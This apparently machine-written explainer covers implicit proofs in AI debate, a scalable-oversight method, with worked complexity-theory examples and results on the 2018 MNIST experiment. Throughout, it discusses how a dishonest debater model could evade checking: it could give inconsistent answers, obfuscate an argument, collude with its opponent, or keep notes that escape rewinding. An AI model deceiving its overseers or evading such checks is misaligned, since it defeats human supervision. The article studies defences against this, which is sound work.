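# Implicit proofs in AI debate: how a limited judge can check one small part of an argument it never reads in full

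## What an implicit proof is

An implicit proof is a complete, checkable argument for a claim, but the judge reads only a small part of it. The judge follows a short path through the argument and ends at a question small enough to answer. The idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or outside help is needed to solve a problem. AI safety researchers have applied it to scalable oversight, the problem of how people, or weaker models they trust, can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too hard to check directly.

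Much of this research concerns AI debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train models. Two powerful models, Alice and Bob, argue before a limited judge. Alice makes a claim and defends it, Bob challenges it, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) formally defined "implicit proof" in this setting, but a bookkeeping example shows the idea more quickly.

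### A ledger with a million entries

Suppose a ledger holds 2^20 numbers, a little over a million, and Alice claims to know their total. The judge can look up an entry and can add two numbers, but has no time to add a million. The judge asks Alice for the totals of the first and second halves of the ledger, and checks that they sum to her original claim. Bob, her opponent, picks the half whose total he says is wrong. Alice splits that half's total in two, the judge checks the addition, and Bob picks again. After 20 rounds, only a claim about a single entry remains. The judge looks up that entry, and Alice wins if her claim about it is correct.

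If Alice's total is false, at least one of her half-totals must be false, because two correct halves would sum to the correct total. Bob picks a false one. The same reasoning holds in every round, so the last claim is also false, and the judge can see this by checking it against the ledger. If Alice's total is true and she splits it correctly each time, Bob can only choose among true claims, and the last one matches the ledger. But if she states the right total and makes one half 50 too high and the other 50 too low, Bob can pursue a false claim, and she loses a debate about a true statement.

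Suppose a ledger's eight entries are 4, 7, 1, 3, 9, 2, 6 and 5. They sum to 37, but Alice claims 38. She says the first half sums to 15 and the second to 23. Bob picks the 23, which she splits into 11 and 12. He picks the 12, which she splits into 6 and 6. Bob then picks the last entry, and the judge checks it and finds a 5. Alice could have put the extra 1 somewhere else, but it has to end up in some entry.

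The implicit proof for the large ledger is the table of all its partial sums: the grand total, the sums of the two halves, the sums of the four quarters, and so on down to the entries themselves. The table has 2^21 − 1 values, about two million. The judge sees 41 of them, the grand total and two in each of the 20 rounds, and does 20 additions and one look-up. Doubling the length of the ledger adds one round.

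In this example, Bob still has to add up the numbers to know which half is false. If Alice had hidden her error in a single entry and Bob chose halves at random, he would reach that entry about once in a million debates. In some problems, Bob can know that one half must be wrong but have no feasible way to tell which, and then the method fails.

The ledger is a smaller version of an example that Irving and colleagues used in 2018. In their example, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below 2^n. She gives the count for each half of the range, and Bob says which count is a lie. They keep halving the disputed range until it contains one number, which the judge tests for primality. For n = 200, the full table of counts would have more than 10^60 entries, too many for any computer to write down. Arithmetic still determines every entry, and the judge would see 401 of them.

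### Human judgement as an oracle

A ledger entry can be looked up, but most of the questions that people want to put to AI systems end in something a person has to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models that judgement as an oracle that answers a written question with yes or no in a single step, and whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle can also stand for other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings.

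A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to search the literature, discard any study with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and fit a statistical model. A program can do some of this, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so each such decision counts as a call to the oracle. A language model could carry out the plan by predicting what an expert would say each time, but an expert who checked every prediction would repeat most of the work.

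In the model of human judgement, a debater that consults the oracle is predicting a human answer from what it learned in training, which takes no human time. When the judge consults the oracle, a real person has to answer. The number of questions the judge asks therefore measures human effort.

Treating people as a black box rules out using two of the best-known theorems about checking long computations efficiently. These are IP = PSPACE, in which a fast judge questions one untrusted prover, and the PCP theorem, in which the judge reads a few random bits of a specially encoded proof. The proofs of both theorems rewrite the computation as algebra, which requires seeing how each step works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false once the computation can call an arbitrary black box, or oracle. A result relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the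 same oracle. The ledger argument relativises because the splitting never depends on how the entries were produced. The same reasoning would work if the final look-up were replaced with any yes-or-no question that the judge can settle.

A real person, unlike a fixed function, may answer the same question differently on different days. The 2023 paper also covers oracles that answer yes at random with some fixed probability. A judge who is reliably wrong about certain questions is harder to handle, because in this model the oracle's answer counts as the truth.

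### The formal definition

A witness is a proposed solution or proof that a known procedure can check, such as the two factors of a large number or a research plan with a justification for every step. A transcript is the step-by-step record of a computation, such as running the checking procedure on a witness.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions for which either answer, if it is the right one, has a witness that a procedure M can check in T steps with the oracle's help. They ask for witnesses on both sides because Alice may have to defend a "no" as well as a "yes". Their Definition 5.1 then describes a decomposition of width q and depth d, which has these parts:

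- A claim splits into q subclaims, each of those splits into q more, and so on for d levels. The subclaims at the bottom are the leaves.
- There is a string of bits u, of length at most q^d. This string is the implicit proof.
- Each leaf names a small set of positions in u. Its correct answer is whatever the oracle replies when it receives the bits at those positions.
- At every higher level, a fixed and quick rule computes the correct answer to a claim from the correct answers to its subclaims.
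- The answer at the very top equals the result of running M on a full witness.

Strictly speaking, u is only the bottom row of the table. In the ledger, where q = 2 and d = 20, u corresponds to the million entries, and the partial sums above are computed from them. The whole table can still be called the proof, because the bottom row determines the rest.

In the simplest case, u is the transcript of M itself. Alice claims that M accepted the witness after T steps and that every step followed the rules. That claim splits into two claims, one that the first half of the steps is right and one that the second half is. After log₂ T halvings, each claim concerns one step. A claim at level k concerns 2^k consecutive steps and is true exactly when both claims beneath it are true, so the combining rule is a logical AND. For an ordinary computer step, the judge needs to see only a handful of earlier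 symbols to check the next one. For a step that consulted the oracle, the judge must also see the question.

Other combining rules are possible. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it, so the rule is a majority vote. The paper also restates the definition as a tree. All parties agree on the combining rule at the start, but Alice produces the subclaims only as the debate reaches them. Each leaf is one question to the oracle, so a judge who visited every leaf would ask q^d questions. With q = 10 subclaims per claim and d = 6 levels, that is a million questions, while a single debate asks one.

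The two versions differ in what exists before the debate starts. In the 2025 definition, a true claim comes with a particular string u, whether or not anyone looks at it. In the tree version, there may be many ways to split the same claim, and Alice's choices determine which argument she is making. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote their definition for a protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of picking one to attack, but their definition doesn't depend on that.

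### How much of the proof the judge reads

The judge reads every line of an ordinary proof, such as a filled-in sudoku or a pair of factors of a number, so the proof cannot be longer than the judge has time to read. Implicit proofs are meant to get around this limit.

A judge can also sample a proof that exists in full somewhere. In the extreme case, the PCP theorem shows that for any problem whose solutions are quick to check, one can encode a solution so that reading three random bits of it gives a meaningful test. In the raw table of partial sums, a false total can involve only one chain of 21 wrong values among two million, which random sampling would almost never hit. The encoding spreads any error through the whole text, so a random sample has a fair chance of finding it. Debate uses no such encoding and relies on Bob to search for the error.

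In a debate, the judge sees only a sub-proof, which is one path of subclaims and the leaf at the end of it (the 41 numbers in the example). On its own, a sub-proof establishes very little, because every figure on the path can be correct and the total still false if the error lies in a half that Bob passed over. The path counts as evidence because Bob wanted to win and this was the best line of attack he could find. Irving and colleagues compare the path to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a spectator can learn something about that tree from one game between strong players.

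### Completeness and soundness

Such a protocol works if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest party with a true claim can win. Soundness means that a false claim loses, except with small probability. In a debate, completeness must hold when an honest Alice faces any Bob, and soundness must hold when an honest Bob faces any Alice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. The exact values matter little if the gap between them is fixed, because the parties can repeat the protocol and take the majority verdict. The ledger game has c = 1 and s = 0, so the right side always wins if it plays correctly.

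The soundness of the ledger game depends entirely on Bob. If he is lazy or colludes with Alice, the judge has almost no protection. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object to debate on this ground, arguing that people need oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any of the models involved. The protocols they study have a single prover and no opponent, and must remain sound even when the prover tries to cheat. They achieve this only for a restricted kind of computation.

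Neither guarantee, as stated, limits how much computation the honest party needs. The 2018 proposal allowed both debaters unlimited computation. Much of the later research aims to keep the honest side's computation within what a real model can do.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them, and the theorems about debate use four of these classes. In the table, n is the length of the question, "polynomial" means growing like n² or n³, and "exponential" means growing roughly like 2^n.

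| Class | What puts a problem in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time | Is this n-digit number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can one colour the n points of this network with three colours so that no two joined points match? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm finds the answer using polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win at Go on an n-by-n board within n² turns? |
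| NEXP | Every "yes" has a witness, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Can one colour a network of 2^n points, which a short program describes, in the same way? |

Each class contains the ones above it. NP is known to be strictly smaller than NEXP, but whether P and NP differ is still open.

For a problem in NP, a judge with polynomial time can read the whole witness, so no implicit proof is needed. For the Go problem, the natural justification is the tree of all possible games, which is far too large to read. For the large network, even the colouring is too long to write out, so it can only be checked if it remains implicit. The ledger problem is in P, but implicit proofs are still useful there because a human judge runs out of time long before a computer does.

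### What holds Alice to a single proof

All of this assumes that there is one argument and that Alice sticks to it. The rules of the ledger game enforce this. Alice must state both half-totals before Bob chooses between them, the two must sum to the total she gave before, and the last claim is about a book she did not write. Even if she improvises, with no full table in mind, she gains no advantage, because any way of splitting a false total leaves at least one false part.

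The difficulty comes when Alice supplies the bottom row herself. Suppose she says that the network of 2^n points has a valid three-colouring, and the judge tests her by asking for the colours of two joined points. If she hears both questions together, she can answer "red" and "blue" every time. She will pass every such test even if no valid colouring exists, because her answers don't have to come from a single colouring.

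The remedy is to ask each question separately, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with each other. A dishonest debater must then either settle all the details in advance, which leaves a definite flaw to find, or give answers that contradict each other. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues ends with a similar step. It runs Alice afresh for each bit of u that the last leaf needs, without access to the earlier debate. Guan and colleagues save a snapshot of the model's state and restore it before each question.

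These devices work for the same reason. If Alice's answer about position j depends only on j, then her answers together form a fixed string, even if it has 2^n entries and she never computes most of them. This condition is strict, and Guan and colleagues stress that their guarantee fails if the model can keep notes anywhere that rewinding does not reset. Alice could instead write down the whole argument before anyone questions her, which also fixes her answers but limits her to arguments short enough to write.

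### Krajíček's implicit proofs

Logicians had been using the term in a different sense since Krajíček's *Implicit proofs* (2004), a paper in proof complexity, which studies how long the proofs of logical formulas have to be. A proof of ℓ bits can be described by a circuit with only log ℓ inputs. Given a position i, the circuit returns the i-th bit of the proof. The circuit can be exponentially smaller than the proof, but it doesn't prove anything by itself, because the bits it returns might not form a valid proof. An implicit proof in Krajíček's sense is therefore the circuit together with a second, ordinary proof, written out in full, that the circuit describes a valid proof.

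The construction makes a proof system much stronger. Krajíček showed that the implicit version of Extended Frege, already a strong system for proving propositional formulas, can efficiently simulate a system that reasons with quantifiers over truth values. According to *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021), the implicit version of resolution, a much weaker system, can simulate extended resolution. The notion is still used, for example in *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026). In *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024), "the implicit proof" means only the long proof that the circuit encodes, which is close to how the term is used in debate.

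The two settings share a structure. A model that can state what is at position j of u corresponds to Krajíček's circuit, and in both settings something else must guarantee that the long string is a valid argument. Krajíček's guarantee is the second proof, which a checker reads in full, with no opponent and no chance of error. The second proof depends on a formula that states exactly what a correct step is. Nobody has such a formula for steps that rest on human judgement, so debate uses Bob and the judge instead.

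## Debate with unlimited debaters: a quick judge and PSPACE

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, Alice and Bob each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The debates serve only as training. A trained model can answer a question without debating it, and the hope is that training has already penalised the kinds of answer the model could not defend.

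Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind again. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. Neither debater lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February, and a debater who suddenly switches to Hawaii loses.

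### One more move, one more quantifier

To work out how much a limited judge could settle in this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and let the debaters compute without limit. H on its own can answer the questions in P. If Alice may make one statement x, H can check x as a witness, which brings in all of NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice has a winning statement exactly when

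∃x ∀y: H accepts (q, x, y)

where q is the question, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". Every further move adds a quantifier. Each fixed number of moves gives one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE.

The 2018 paper matches these levels to ways of training a model. In supervised learning, people supply the answers, as in P. In reinforcement learning, they only have to recognise a good answer, as in NP. Debate is for answers that people could not judge without an opponent to point out the flaws.

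A yes-or-no problem is in the class DEBATE if there is a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial limit on the debate's length such that Alice can force a win whenever the correct answer is yes and Bob can force a win whenever it is no. For any polynomial-time judge, length limit and question, one of the two can force a win. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the rule for negating quantifiers: if it is false that some x beats every y, then every x has some y that beats it.

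The central theorem is that DEBATE = PSPACE. Irving and colleagues wrote out a proof of one half, that every problem in PSPACE has such a debate. The other half follows from a standard argument about searching through games.

### A formula as a game

The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas. These are statements about variables that are each true (1) or false (0), with a quantifier in front for every variable. For example:

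∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (exactly one of y and z)

To debate whether the formula is true, Alice sets the ∃ variables and Bob sets the ∀ variables, in the order they appear. The judge then puts the three values into the part after the colon and evaluates it once. Alice wins if the result is true.

Alice should open with x = 1, which satisfies the first bracket whatever Bob does. If Bob sets y = 1, she answers with z = 0. The judge finds that both brackets hold, and she wins. If Bob sets y = 0, she answers with z = 1 and wins again, so the formula is true. If she had opened with x = 0, Bob could have set y = 0, and the first bracket would have failed whatever she did next.

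The order of the quantifiers matters. If the formula began ∃x ∃z ∀y, with the same two brackets, Alice would have to fix z before Bob picked y. Bob could then make the second bracket, and so the whole formula, false by copying her z. He would have a winning strategy, and that strategy would prove that the answer is no. NP is lopsided by comparison, because a network with a valid three-colouring has a short witness, but nobody knows of a short witness for every network that can't be three-coloured.

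### Every problem in PSPACE has a debate

Games like this cover all of PSPACE, because a fast program can rewrite any question in PSPACE as a quantified formula of polynomial length. The rewriting relies on the same halving as the ledger game. Suppose a deterministic program's snapshot, which is its memory and its position in the code at one moment, fits in 100 bits. There are 2^100 possible snapshots, and a program that returned to an earlier one would loop forever, so any run that finishes takes fewer than 2^100 steps. That limit is about 10^30, which is still far too many steps to write down.

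Alice claims that the program gets from its starting snapshot to one in which it has answered yes. She names the snapshot halfway through. If her claim is false, then for any midpoint she names, the program either does not get from the start to the midpoint in half the time or does not get from the midpoint to the end in the other half. Bob points to a false half, and Alice names its midpoint. After 100 rounds, Alice is claiming that the two remaining snapshots are one step apart, and the judge runs that step. Alice has written 100 snapshots, or 10,000 bits, and Bob has written 100 bits. Written as a formula, each round adds "there exists a midpoint" and "for both halves".

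Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this game as a full protocol in their 2023 paper. For a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the judge's work grows in proportion to S log T. The judge queries the oracle at most once, and only if the disputed step consulted it.

The same game could check a simulation of, say, a physical process over exponentially many steps, as long as each snapshot is short and nothing happens by chance. Irving and colleagues pointed out that when chance is involved, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and no single step shows that she cheated. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the theorem, but the researchers thought real models would probably be unable to learn the resulting game.

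### No debate goes beyond PSPACE

For the other direction, take any problem that has a debate with N bits of messages and a polynomial-time judge. A program can find out which side wins by trying every possible debate, checking whether at least one option leads to a win for Alice at each of her moves, and whether every option does at each of Bob's. The program stores only the current debate, its results so far at each position, and the judge's working, which it erases after each debate. With N = 40 there are about a trillion debates to try, but the stored results take up only a few bits for each of the 40 positions. PSPACE limits memory but not time, so the problem is in PSPACE.

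A debate under these rules therefore cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. Reaching NEXP requires changing the rules to let the debaters question separate copies of each other.

The theorem relativises because neither half of the proof depends on how the judge's algorithm works. If H queries an oracle, Alice and Bob play as before, and the search program passes H's queries to the oracle.

### The implicit proof is a strategy

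When Alice is right, the full justification for her answer is a winning strategy, which consists of an opening move and a reply to every sequence of moves Bob could make. For the three-variable formula, it fits on one line (set x to 1, then set z to the opposite of y). In a formula with 40 alternating variables, Bob sets 20, so a strategy has 2^20 branches, a little over a million. The judge reads one branch, which is 40 bits. With 400 variables, a strategy has about 10^60 branches, and the judge reads 400 bits.

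In the ledger game, arithmetic fixes every partial sum, but Alice may have many winning strategies, and she does not have to commit to one in advance. She sees Bob's earlier moves before each of her own, so she can set z to 0 on one branch and to 1 on another without contradicting herself. A colouring of a huge network, however, must stay the same on every branch, and an ordinary debate cannot hold Alice to a single colouring.

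### Why one prover is not enough

Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE (journal version, 1992). The theorem means that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge who can pick random numbers of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, so Bob would be unnecessary if PSPACE were the only goal.

Shamir's proof turns the formula into a polynomial. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. When x and y are 0 or 1, these expressions give the right truth values. They also have values at other numbers, where the formula has no meaning. For example, the expression for "x or y" equals −11 when x = 7 and y = 3. The proof does all this arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a large prime p, where results wrap round like the hours on a clock.

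The quantifiers turn into arithmetic too. Let f(y) be the value of the rest of the formula for a given y. Then "for all y" becomes f(0) × f(1), and "there exists a y" becomes f(0) + f(1) − f(0) × f(1). The protocol removes the variables one at a time:

1. The prover sends the judge the whole polynomial f.
2. The judge checks that f(0) and f(1) combine to give the value that the prover has claimed so far.
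3. The judge picks a random number r from the field, and the prover must now justify the value f(r).

A random choice of r is enough to catch a false polynomial because, unlike a false ledger, it is wrong almost everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with degree 3 and a prime near a billion, the chance that r is one of those points is about three in a billion. Some extra steps keep the degree from growing with each quantifier. Once every variable has a random value, the judge computes the value of the original polynomial unaided, and a prover who has lied will almost certainly fail this last check.

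The last check fails when the formula calls an oracle. The judge would need the oracle's answer at points such as (7, 3), but an oracle answers only questions written in bits. If the oracle is a person deciding whether a study has a clear flaw, no question corresponds to the point (7, 3). A polynomial can match the oracle's answers to every real question, but computing its value at a random point generally requires all of those answers, and there are exponentially many.

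A cleverer protocol with one prover could not solve this problem in general. Suppose there are 2^30 possible questions, about a billion, and a prover claims that a person would say yes to an odd number of them. A program could check this with very little memory by going through the questions and tracking whether the number of yeses so far is odd or even. Suppose also that some protocol lets an honest prover convince a judge who asks the person only 1,000 of the questions. Now change the person's answer to one question, picked at random. The number of yeses becomes even, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages an honest one would have sent before the change. The judge will notice only if the changed question is among the 1,000, and the chance of that is about one in a million. The judge therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

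With two debaters, the same claim is easy to check. They play the ledger game with "odd" and "even" in place of totals, and after 30 rounds the judge asks the person one question. Bob helps by telling the judge where to look. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) conclude more generally that adding a second, competing prover is a way to recover a result that relativises.

### Must every useful result relativise?

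Chen and colleagues quote a rule proposed in 2025 by the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which says that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that the judge is ultimately a person, and nobody can extend a person's judgement to a finite field.

It is a rule of thumb and doesn't rest on an exact definition of a non-relativising result. Proof techniques that fail in the presence of an oracle are often the stronger ones, so someone may yet find a use for them. The rule also applies only to judges that resemble people. If an ordinary program can do the judging, the algebraic methods become available again. Chen and colleagues point to work by Amit, Goldwasser and others on models that prove their own answers correct, for computations that already have interactive proofs. Chen and colleagues have also found single-prover protocols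 that relativise, for restricted kinds of computation.

A protocol can also satisfy the rule and still fail. An oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human judgement, but it does not limit what the debaters can work out.

### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They let the debaters see a whole image and the judge only a few of its pixels, using this difference in knowledge to represent a difference in ability.

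The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to name a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, whose values they could not fake, until the judge had seen six, or four in the case of the second judge. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated as more likely.

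The players were search algorithms rather than trained models. They picked each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations, and could consult the judge network to see how each one would end. For every image, the liar tried all nine false digits and won if any of them succeeded. In a second version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The table gives the share of games the honest player won.

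| Pixels shown | Who moves first | Liar free to change digit | Liar names a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and about half of that gain depended on making the liar choose a digit in advance. Irving and colleagues connected this to theory, where short debates work because declaring an argument at the start leaves fewer arguments to cover. Whichever side moved second had an advantage.

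Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially likely to mistake a 5 for an 8, or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player had no way to show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

This is weak evidence about debate in general. There was no argument to break into parts, and the players could test their moves on the same judge that would decide the game, which nobody can do with a human judge. Even so, the liar won on 11.1% of the images.

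The team also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel, whose colour was guaranteed to be genuine. Debaters could still make arguments that relied on many pixels the judge never saw. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so if he didn't, he was in effect admitting that she was right. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest side usually won in informal play, and left a proper experiment for later.

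### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly before a judge who makes no mistakes. In the snapshot game, Bob may have to run the program for about 2^99 steps to learn which half of Alice's claim is false. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took the theorem to mean that human supervision need not be the bottleneck if the models are capable enough and people can train them to play well.

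Debaters have to learn perfect play through training, and the plan was self-play, in which a model practises against a copy of itself. Self-play had produced superhuman players of Go and chess, but Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theoretical guarantee it would work for debate. One worry was a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to practise on, and then lying starts to win again. They also did not know whether debaters who were close to perfect would still be mostly honest.

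Another problem is that some questions need a longer debate than the rules allow. Irving and colleagues wanted Alice to be able to say so and to win if she was right. In a game limited to 100 moves, she could claim that the question will not be resolved in time, then try to prevent a result until the moves run out. If Bob can force a result before then, he shows that she was wrong.

In theory, the judge needs little memory. DEBATE = PSPACE still holds if the judge sees only a few consecutive statements at a time. An amateur can check a game of Go in a similar way, by confirming that each move is legal and counting the final score. But Irving and colleagues suspected that people would be more prone to error if they judged arguments this way.

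The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on their central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The theorem doesn't need to assume this separately, because when the correct answer is no, Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice says, and unlimited computing power lets him find it. The claim may or may not hold for real models and judges, and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle it for a given setting. Chen and colleagues regard this claim as the most troubling part of the proposal, because it requires at least one of the models to have an incentive to be truthful. They also doubt that the two models can be relied on to have equal abilities, which Irving and colleagues had hoped to ensure by using the same network for both debaters.

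## Cross-examination: proofs too long to write down

The snapshot game only works if Alice can write out each snapshot in full. If the program uses more memory than the debate has room for, she has to summarise, and many different memory states fit the same summary. She can then defend a wrong answer without ever naming an exact midpoint. If Bob attacks the first half of the run, she can say she meant a midpoint that the program reaches from the start, and if he attacks the second half, one that leads to her answer, even though no midpoint does both.

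Barnes and colleagues saw the same trick in ordinary language when people debated physics questions. In their example with prime numbers, Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, made up of three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If Bob challenges the three, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the two, she lists 5 and 7. She has counted 5 twice, which is hard to notice because "between 5 and 10" can either include or exclude 5.

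The proposed remedy is cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from just after she made the claim. He asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he plans to attack. If it answers yes, he objects that the two ranges overlap. If it answers no, he attacks the claimed count of two primes, because 7 is the only prime left in that range.

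Under the 2020 rules, questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long. Bob could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who did not have to read the rest. If the copy dodged the question, he could quote that answer when Alice later relied on the claim. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

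Some papers use "cross-examination" to mean something else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) use it for a game in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one faulty step. This game does not require any copies.

### How separate copies commit Alice

In the game with the oversized memory, Bob can now ask a copy of Alice for, say, bit 812 of the memory after step 5,000. Every copy starts from the same point, before the debate, and receives only one question. If the model always gives the same reply to the same question, its possible replies form a fixed table with an entry for every bit at every step.

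Bob plays the snapshot game against this table. In each round he picks a half of the run that contains a faulty step, until one step remains. A single step involves only a few bits of memory, so the judge can read them and check it. If Alice gives different values for those bits, Bob asks a copy of Alice from before the debate the same question and shows the judge the contradiction.

Real models answer with some randomness. Suppose each of Alice's copies has a 60% chance of saying that a certain bit is 1, and otherwise says 0. If Bob asks ten copies, the chance that they all agree is about 0.6%, so he can almost always show the judge two conflicting answers. Alice could make contradictions rare by giving the same answer 99.9% of the time, but that would effectively commit her to it. Barnes and colleagues hold her to whichever answer her copies give more than half the time.

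An honest Alice is safe as long as her copies agree. If several tables would support her claim, the copies need a shared rule for choosing one, such as taking the first valid table in numerical order.

### A formula with 10^30 variables

Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. We can see how using Succinct-SAT, which is among the hardest problems in NEXP in the sense that a fast program can rewrite any other NEXP problem as a case of it.

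The problem is to decide whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause lists three variables and a value for each, and it is satisfied if at least one variable has its listed value. The formula is too long to write down, so a small circuit describes it. Given the number of a clause, the circuit returns that clause's three variables and their listed values.

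Suppose the variables have 100-bit numbers and the clauses have 120-bit numbers. There are then about 10^30 variables and 10^36 clauses. The implicit proof is a list of 10^30 values that satisfies them all. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice claims that such a list exists.
2. Bob names one clause by its number.
3. The judge runs the circuit on that number to find out which variables are in the clause.
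4. The judge asks three separate copies of Alice for the value of one variable each. No copy learns which clause is in dispute or what the other copies were asked.
5. Alice wins if the three values satisfy the clause.

Say the circuit returns this clause:

(variable 7 is true) or (variable 12 is false) or (variable 30 is true)

The copies reply that variable 7 is false, variable 12 is true and variable 30 is false. All three conditions fail, so Alice loses. A copy asked only about variable 30 can't tell that this clause needs it to be true, and another clause may need it to be false.

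A formula with two variables and four short clauses shows why a false claim always fails:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

Each of the four ways to set x and y breaks exactly one clause. For example, setting both to true breaks the last one. If Alice could see which clause Bob had named, she could always satisfy it. Her copies can't see it, so their answers amount to one of the four settings, and Bob names the clause that setting breaks.

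The large formula works the same way. If it can be satisfied, all the copies answer from the first satisfying list, so every clause holds. If it can't, at least one clause fails no matter how the copies answer. The judge reads 120 bits from Bob and three from Alice.

The argument also relativises, because the judge only runs the circuit on an ordinary clause number. If the circuit queries an oracle, the judge can make the same query.

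Such debates can settle at least every problem in NEXP. If Bob defends the list and Alice attacks it, the same protocol handles the opposite question, whether a formula has no satisfying list, and nobody has shown that this problem is in NEXP. Competition has a similar effect in games where each player sees only part of the situation. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) studies how hard it is to decide whether a team can expect a positive reward. This problem is among the hardest in NEXP when all the players cooperate, and among the hardest in NEXP with an oracle for NP when teams compete.

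### MIP = NEXP: separated provers and no opponent

In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a judge can verify claims in NEXP without opposing debaters. Their theorem is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proof. A fast judge questions two or more provers, who may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once questioning starts. They all argue for the same side, and the judge must catch them even if they are all lying.

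Separating the provers commits them in much the same way as copying Alice does. In a simple version described by Guan and colleagues, the judge asks one prover every question, then asks a second prover one of those questions, chosen at random, and rejects if the two answers differ. The second prover hears only one question, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If the first prover departs from that table even once in 100 questions, the judge has at least a 1% chance of noticing.

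This check is weak. Suppose a protocol would wrongly accept a false claim a third of the time if the prover's answers were fixed. If it asks 100 questions and relies on this check instead, it can wrongly accept up to 99.3% of the time. To bring that back down to a third, the judge would have to run the whole procedure about 165 times and accept only if every run passed.

Without Bob, the judge also has to find the broken clause, and if only one clause in 10^36 is broken, picking clauses at random will almost certainly miss it. The classical proof therefore has the provers encode their list of values as a polynomial over a finite field, as in Shamir's theorem, so that one wrong value changes the encoding almost everywhere. The last check again needs values that an oracle can't supply, so MIP = NEXP does not relativise either. Guan and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the oracle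 can also answer questions about field elements, but a human judge can't answer such questions.

Debate with cross-examination avoids the algebra, but it is sound only if Bob wants to expose Alice and can find the clause she has broken.

### Pointers into an endless table

Bob must also be able to write down the number of the clause he disputes. Christiano's idea of pointers removes that limit. A pointer is a short label that stands for a position number or a piece of text, however large.

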